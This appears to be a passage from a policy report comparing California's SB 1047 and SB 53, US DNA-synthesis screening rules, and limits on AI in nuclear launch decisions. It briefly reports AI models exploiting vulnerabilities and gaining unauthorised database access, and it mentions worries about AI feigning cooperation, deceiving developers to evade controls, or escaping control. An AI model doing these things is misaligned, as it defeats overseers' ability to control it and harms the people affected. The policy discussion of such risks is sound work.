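Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill. So did Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year. According to Local News Matters (2024), he said he saw OpenAI's safety procedures breached in 2022, when Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly, though he thought the bill did not go far enough.

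Meta, Google, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders opposed SB 1047. Some opponents objected to the bill's requirements, and others to a state imposing them.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made both complaints in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. On the bill's content, the firm argued that AI start-ups were already raising more than $100 million to train models, so the threshold would soon apply to many of them. It also argued that auditors had no standard measures of safety to apply, and that company officers would have to swear to guesses about catastrophic risk under penalty of perjury. Large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle these requirements, it said, but start-ups did not. On state action, it argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and would bind developers who had no connection with California. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047*,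 an interview on the firm's website, proposed regulating high-risk applications and malicious users instead.

Legislators addressed some of these objections before the bill passed. The final section on compliance statements did not mention perjury, and it exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests. The firm had feared that competitors would use such requests.

Meta objected mostly to the bill's content. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its complaint about "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Meta, which released its models for anyone to download, also argued that developers would stop doing this if they were responsible for everything other people did with their code. The final bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer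 still had to take reasonable care over some of the modified versions other people made, which is hard once the model is on those people's computers.

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 almost entirely because it was a state bill. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that weapons risks were a national security matter that only the federal government had the expertise to manage. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since even OpenAI's comments on the safety protocols were about which government should enforce them.

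Anthropic had asked for amendments and obtained many of them. In a letter to Newsom on the same day, it concluded, without being certain, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). It did not object to California acting, because it did not expect Congress to act in time. It still worried about the bill's content, such as the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

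The same letter distinguished disclosure from enforcement. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in requiring companies to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, but warned that with disclosure alone, a company could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives too, and suggested liability, insurance, or private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes.

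Almost nobody attacked the clauses protecting whistleblowers. Local News Matters found that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators lengthy letters that said little about these protections. The companies may have thought it unwise to attack whistleblowers in public, but the clauses were an early sign of what both sides might accept.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted".

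His stated reason doesn't explain very well why he later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also applies regardless of how people use a model. The more important change was in what developers above the threshold had to do.

### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) appeared about two weeks after the veto. Its authors were Ball and Kokotajlo, who still disagreed about the bill but had found in private conversation that they agreed about much else. They made four proposals, which governments could turn into law or companies could adopt voluntarily:

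1. A developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, even if it has not released the model. It would not have to explain how it achieved this, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. It should publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Users could then tell whether a model's odd behaviour was intentional.
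3. It should publish its "safety case", meaning its reasons for believing that a model will behave as intended, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It could redact secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
4. The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought SB 1047's final whistleblower clauses were close to ideal.

Their shared reason was that the public could not sensibly decide whether to regulate AI when the most advanced research was taking place inside a few companies that rarely published it. A company might even build a system of world-changing power largely in secret, which they considered incompatible with republican government.

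They each gave their reasons in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Kokotajlo thought that if a company succeeded in building human-level AI soon, it would not understand the system well enough to control it, and the AI might pretend to cooperate while waiting for an opportunity to act. He also worried about who would control the system and what they would do with that power. He had lost hope that OpenAI would handle this responsibly, so he wanted outsiders to be able to see what was going on.

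Ball thought that some of the risks and some of the hype were overblown, because institutions take longer to adopt a technology than people expect. He also said that any rule was very likely to make the problem it addressed worse in some important way. For someone who believes this, requiring disclosure is safer than prescribing conduct. But he was impressed by how well Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021 what AI would be like in 2024, and said he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's forecasts of catastrophe.

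Ball represents the accelerationists better than anyone who worked on the joint essay by the *AI 2027* team and the Princeton researchers. He does not follow e/acc, but he had campaigned against the best-known AI safety bill in America, and he later advised the Trump White House on AI and then joined OpenAI. Still, he spoke only for himself in 2024. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, liked the four proposals but doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith, and thought the law should also require third-party testing.

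### From the California Report to a new bill

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report recommended an approach known as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

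Anthropic had welcomed the group's draft. In its response, it pointed out that not every company documented its tests publicly, and said the state could deal with this in a "light-touch way that does not impede innovation".

Meanwhile, voluntary disclosure was looking less dependable. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a company describes a model and its tests. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on significant new models, though some people argued that the promise did not specify when. For several weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities at all.

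People also debated whom a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025) that it should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. Wiener's new bill based coverage on both model size and company size. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### How SB 53 works

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later retraining. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold and $80 million in revenue would have a few of the law's duties. If its revenue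 rose to $600 million, it would have all of the law's duties the following year.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It has to describe how they:

- decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduce such risks, and review them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- use third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
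- protect unreleased models from theft
- identify and respond to serious incidents

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

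SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer can comply by promising little and doing only that, as Anthropic had warned in 2024. A developer can also lower its standards, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But it breaks the law if it skips a particular test that it has promised to run.

With each new frontier model, every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

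A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

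Breaking the disclosure rules carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the same rules but do not face this fine.

### What changed between the bills

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Change |
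|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Compute threshold kept, revenue threshold added |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it | Kept without the duty of care |
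| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a public transparency report | Ban dropped, report added |
| Use inside the company | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with confidential risk summaries for the state | Ban dropped, summaries added |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement | Dropped |
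| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Describe how third parties are used | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, usually slower |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Kept, narrower |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement | Dropped |
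| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause or threaten harm | $1 million per violation | Much lower |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None | Dropped |
| Public computing | Plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute | The same | Kept |

For the cheapest model under SB 1047, with a training cost of just over $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first harmful violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

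Ball and Kokotajlo's proposals were only partly adopted. Companies don't have to tell the public about new capabilities when they first observe them, though the state may learn something from the confidential summaries. Nor do companies have to publish the principles they train their models to follow. They publish summaries of risk assessments, but not a reasoned case that a model is safe. The whistleblower clauses are the closest to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, although they protect fewer people than the version the two had praised.

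### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and called it a "solid path" towards thoughtful governance. Sources conflict on whether Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed it. Industry Insider counts them among the largest and most vocal opponents, and reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom to warn of duplicate requirements at the state, federal and international levels. But *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a Politico report that neither company publicly opposed the bill.

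After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". It may have been referring to a clause that can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* notes that trade groups that included some of these companies had asked for a veto. A company could therefore stay fairly quiet while its association objected.

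OpenAI's position had changed little, because it still wanted federal rules, but Meta's had changed more. In 2024 Meta objected to being held to standards that did not exist and to being responsible for other people's use of its models. SB 53 imposes neither requirement.

Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed to SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, conceded that the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but warned that it could squeeze them out and entrench the largest companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. That warning is weaker than it was in 2024, since most of the duties and all of the fines for non-disclosure start at $500 million in revenue. McCune described the biggest danger as the precedent for state action, predicting 50 different sets of rules that start-ups would lack the resources to navigate. The firm's main objection had shifted from the content of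 the rules to the fact that a state was setting them, though it still objected to the content.

Safety groups backed SB 53, though it gave them much less than they had asked for a year earlier. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among SB 53's sponsors, and more than 20 groups concerned with technology and young people's safety wrote to Newsom in support. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called it "a step forward" but wrote on X that it still needed stronger minimum standards for risk and technically robust third-party evaluations. He also thought the penalties were relatively weak.

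### The first year and the laws that followed

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control of an AI system.

Eleven months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ball was one of the paper's advisers. The paper called the law a critical first step, but California still had to make many of the decisions that will determine how demanding it is, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The paper also said the state needed more capacity to evaluate models and a response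 to recursive self-improvement.

Ziosi and colleagues describe incidents that year in which AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, but SB 53 would not necessarily require developers to report them. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it.

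SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition would have covered a model that did something no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Ziosi and colleagues recommend making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and SB 53's narrower definition is one reason it might not.

It is too early to judge how well companies have complied. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymized annual summaries until January 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. Anyone can check whether a company has put a framework on its website, but mostly only the company and its staff can see whether it follows the framework.

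New York was still considering its own bill when Newsom signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ziosi and colleagues write that by November 2026 the law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This partly supports McCune's prediction that other states would follow. It gives less support to the claim that start-ups would face a patchwork, because a company can reuse most of the same documents under similar laws, even if each state can interpret its law differently. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz can still ask Congress to override all the state laws, whatever they contain.

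### Evidence or convenience

Disclosure may suit both camps because each expects the evidence to prove it right. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that an uninformed public could pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when AI required action. People who think the danger is exaggerated will worry more about the first mistake and safety advocates more about the second, but both can want the same facts published. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* similarly argues that, although views differ on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, disclosure would help policymakers find out whether they need further regulation.

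A simpler explanation is that disclosure was the least burdensome measure anyone had asked for. The leading developers already published safety frameworks, and Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to write their voluntary commitments into law. Ball and Kokotajlo recommended transparency partly because it had fewer downsides than other rules and was more likely to win broad support. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, promoted transparency in Transformer on the grounds that "we're not stepping in and telling [the companies] what they have to do".

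The fate of the four proposals favours the simpler explanation, at least for the companies. A developer confident that the evidence would vindicate it should have been happy to publish the most revealing evidence, such as what its unreleased models can do and why it believes they are safe. Under SB 53, developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, and what they must report about internal use goes to the state in confidence. There may be other reasons for these limits, including trade secrets and the danger of helping people misuse a model. But the companies that accepted the law agreed to little that they were not already doing voluntarily, and Andreessen Horowitz, which ought to have welcomed proof that the fears were overblown, opposed even these requirements.

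The argument about evidence explains Ball's position better. He asked for more disclosure than the law eventually required, even though the veto had just given his side what it wanted.

Even people who want the evidence may disagree about what it means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, no single finding would have brought the sceptics and the concerned group much closer together. A year of safety reports without a catastrophe would reassure a sceptic much more than it would reassure Kokotajlo, who expects the worst danger to come from systems more capable than today's.

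Kokotajlo also saw publishing safety plans as only a start. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a later project of his, discusses who should have real-time access to data centres and who should know about experiments and training runs while they are under way. This transparency would be part of an agreement between the United States and China that does not require either to trust the other. An accelerationist can support SB 53 and still reject nearly all of this plan.

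## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Unlike SB 53, which puts duties on AI developers, gene synthesis screening puts them on companies that make custom DNA. These companies check what each customer is ordering and who the customer is, which does not slow AI development. Joe Biden and Donald Trump took opposite views of AI regulation, but both ordered screening for federally funded research. In June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked Congress to require screening nationwide.

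### What a supplier checks

A biologist who needs a particular gene can order it online. This has sped up the development of vaccines and lets small teams do work that once required a major institution. It could also let someone obtain genetic material from a dangerous germ, so many suppliers screen orders before they ship anything. Screening has four parts:

1. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
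2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
3. If an order is doubtful, the supplier looks into it, and may refuse it or refer it to the authorities.
4. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can trace the material later.

Suppose a university laboratory orders the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein. The gene matches nothing on the list of dangerous sequences, so the supplier ships it. If the laboratory orders a sequence from a dangerous virus, the supplier has to find out who wants it and why. The reason may well be legitimate, such as vaccine research.

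Biologists worried about this long before chatbots existed, but AI has made the worry more urgent. FAI's open letter to legislators, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), points out that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. It calls the evidence about the present danger "genuinely mixed", but warns that a lack of knowledge may no longer stop people who want biological weapons.

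Screening DNA orders also avoids the difficult decision of which AI models to regulate. Melissa Hopkins notes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that Evo 2, the largest AI model for biology in mid-2025, took 2.25×10²⁴ computing operations to train. That is about 2% of the threshold in SB 53, so a law with that threshold would not cover it. A supplier can screen an order no matter which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

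### From Biden's AI order to Trump's biology order

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that people could misuse the technology. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to organise voluntary safeguards. The Department of Health and Human Services published guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but could not enforce it. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* found that most but not all commercial suppliers had promised, through the consortium, to screen orders. Biosecurity experts had been recommending compulsory screening for decades.

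In his October 2023 order on AI, Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding. OSTP published the framework in April 2024. It relied on the threat of losing a grant, as NIH had after Asilomar. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the framework covered both synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. OSTP revised the framework that September, partly so that suppliers would not have to check customers who ordered listed sequences with no known risk, as OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) records.

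Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which left the future of the framework in doubt. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), a biosecurity research centre, asked the new administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the framework. On 5 May Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that renewed the funding rule and gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. CRS (2026), Congress's research service, quotes the order as requiring screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The order also required a strategy for buyers without federal funding, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner article that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also published.

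Trump cancelled an AI order as harmful regulation but kept its DNA-screening rule by moving it into an order about biology. He could do this because the case for screening never depended on any particular view of AI.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025 the White House published its main statement on AI, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, and under the plan, agencies were to find and repeal rules that hold AI back. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan's main staff drafter was Ball, the SB 1047 opponent who had worked with Kokotajlo on transparency.

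The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI policies, has a section called "Invest in Biosecurity". It recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and machines with robust screening of sequences and customers. It also directs officials to "create enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and calls for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

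This was stricter than the Biden framework and close to what biosecurity groups had wanted. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins centre, wrote in her guide that the screening requirement was one of the centre's main recommendations for the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, mostly wanted the rule to be harder to undo. The group's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress to put the funding requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations".

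The plan also overlapped with safety advocates' other requests. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), controlling AI systems, and making them resistant to attack. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also called for a better science of measuring AI and more AI experts in government, both of which were on Arnold and Toner's 2024 agenda.

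The White House argued for interpretability research because the armed forces can't make full use of a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Safety advocates want the same research because a developer who doesn't understand a model can't be sure that it is aligned. Both could support the programme, but it required nothing of AI developers. The evaluations were to take place "in partnership with" the companies, under what Hopkins describes as voluntary agreements, and the plan did not propose letting CAISI block a release.

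### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026, people from both camps signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening and recordkeeping compulsory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and for manufacturers of the machines that make it. The letter says, "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI." It is the best evidence that people from both camps support a legal requirement.

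The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator. All the organisations these five lead or founded, except Anthropic, had opposed SB 1047. Other signatories with a record of wanting faster technological progress include Ball, the economist Alex Tabarrok and Jason Crawford, who runs the Roots of Progress Institute. More cautious signatories include Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Geoff Ralston, who founded the Safe AI Fund. Kapoor, who co-wrote the joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, also signed.

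The list of signatories leaves out the people at the extremes, including Andreessen, Verdon, the e/acc founder, Kokotajlo, and the best-known campaigners for a pause. They may have had no objection, and perhaps nobody asked them. The signatories still represent a wider range of opinion than in any earlier agreement about AI. Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, also signed, as did executives from several other DNA companies that would have to do the screening.

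Like Andreessen Horowitz on AI, the signatories wanted a single national standard rather than a patchwork of state laws. But they also suggested that states consider acting, using existing federal and industry guidelines.

### The rules in late 2026

OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline by 15 months. CRS still could not find a replacement for the framework in July 2026. Three weeks after the open letter came out, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, quoted it in a letter to OSTP's director about the risks of AI and synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

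The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027. The table compares it with the 2024 framework, based on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the pages on the framework.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
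| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, using screening systems that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Also, the machine must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Operators of screening systems also report them directly to federal authorities |

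The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test suppliers with mock orders. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Breaches should be much easier to recognise than they were when suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

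Regulators will have to do most of the recognising of good screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) want public disclosures to stay vague enough not to help anyone with bad intentions. Safety advocates usually want AI companies to publish as much as possible about their safeguards, but publishing the details of DNA screening could do harm.

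The policy does not bind a company or laboratory that takes no federal money, and Trump's successor could revise it. Only Congress can fix both problems. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither is law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological dangers, is already asking the next Congress to pass a combined version.

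### Why agreement was easy and legislation slow

AI safety advocates and accelerationists both want to keep biological weapons from terrorists. Accelerationists have an extra reason, because a biological attack is the disaster most likely to lead to a crackdown that would slow AI. Hopkins argued in her guide that an AI-assisted attack, or a loss of public trust, could set back American dominance in AI.

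Screening also costs AI developers almost nothing, because DNA suppliers do the work and pay for it. Less charitably, AI companies can show concern about biological weapons by supporting a rule for another industry, without accepting any new duty to test their own models. But the Office of Senator Cotton lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. The Johns Hopkins centre said in February 2026 that many leading American firms already followed the bill's standards (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). These firms pay for screening while some competitors don't, so a law that applied to every supplier would remove this disadvantage.

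Binding rules took surprisingly long given how much support they had. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, blames gridlock in Congress and limits on jurisdiction. The voluntary system may have contributed, because a legislator could reasonably think that most suppliers were already screening orders. A measure without organised opponents may also lack supporters willing to give up another bill to get it passed. None of this explains why OSTP was 15 months late with a policy that the president had ordered and the administration's AI plan had endorsed.

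The two camps still agreed when screening moved from promises to rules with penalties. The signatories explicitly asked for screening to be required by law, and the administration chose to verify it rather than take suppliers' word. But the two camps have not yet faced a screening rule that slows AI down. The administration's separate policy on hazardous biology, issued in July 2026, stopped federal funding for some experiments but only set up a group to monitor AI's role in such research, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

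### Cost, foreign suppliers and benchtop machines

Most of the remaining objections come from people who support screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, gives several experts' views of the November policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called verification real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a heavy workload for biosafety staff at research institutions.

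The usual reply about cost is that large suppliers already screen routinely. Monrad and colleagues' goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. Neither point answers Endy's objection, because suppliers depend on NIST to verify the screening systems they must use, and NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding".

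Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, since large suppliers could press for standards that small rivals can't afford to meet. She recommends building on NIST's benchmarks for what a screening system can detect. If the standard depends on performance, a small company with a good system should be able to meet it.

American rules also don't apply abroad, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out in Wang's article. But foreign suppliers want American customers, and Hopkins thinks that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it around the world without a treaty. Hopkins also notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The Action Plan proposed working with allies on adoption once the American system had matured. Some diplomacy would still be needed, because a supplier that sells little to Americans would have less reason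 to join.

With a benchtop machine, there may be no outside supplier to screen each order. The November policy therefore requires that the machine not run until it receives authorisation. Gronvall objected that this rule covers only new machines, and laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require it. Fewer uncovered machines should remain in use as laboratories replace their equipment.

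Gronvall also thinks screening is one tool among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals for a pandemic, whether natural or man-made. Accelerationists should find that easy to support, since Buterin wants to speed up this kind of protective technology.

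## Two prohibitions: AI launching nuclear weapons and AI-made sexual images

People who disagree about how fast AI should develop have accepted some outright bans, as well as requirements on companies such as DNA screening. One ban would keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, and another forbids AI-made sexual images of real people who have not consented. Neither stops anyone from building more capable AI. A ban on developing superintelligence would, and accelerationists rejected the one that many safety advocates asked for in October 2025.

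### The decision to use nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. The statement is one sentence in the meeting summary and came with no inspections or penalties.

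Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the leaders' agreement was not a response to an imminent risk that either country would give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him calling human control a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". The two governments agreed on this practice while still disagreeing about export controls, but this was an agreement between rival governments, not between safety advocates and accelerationists.

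In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would control every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official urged Russia and China to make the same promise. Xi partly did so in Lima, but Russia had not. The Lima statement covers two of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.

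Congress has been cautious about putting the principle into law. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 instead contains a statement of policy, and ignoring it is not an offence. Under this policy, AI should not compromise the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

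### What the wording leaves open

The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Many other tasks lead up to a launch or follow from the decision.

| Task | Does the Lima wording reserve it for people? |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Detecting a possible missile attack | No |
| Recommending targets or a response | No |
| Confirming and passing on the order | Unclear |

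Suppose an AI system classifies a signal as an incoming missile, estimates that it will land in ten minutes, and ranks three possible responses. The president chooses the top-ranked one. A human made the decision, but almost everything the president knew came from the AI. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could contribute to a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information. The joint essay by the *AI 2027* team and the Princeton researchers opposed giving current AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, but that position also doesn't cover cases where a human decides based on what the AI reports.

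There are reasons not to ban AI from all of these tasks. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and AI could improve how they process and verify information, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). A system that correctly identified a false alarm could prevent a war. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

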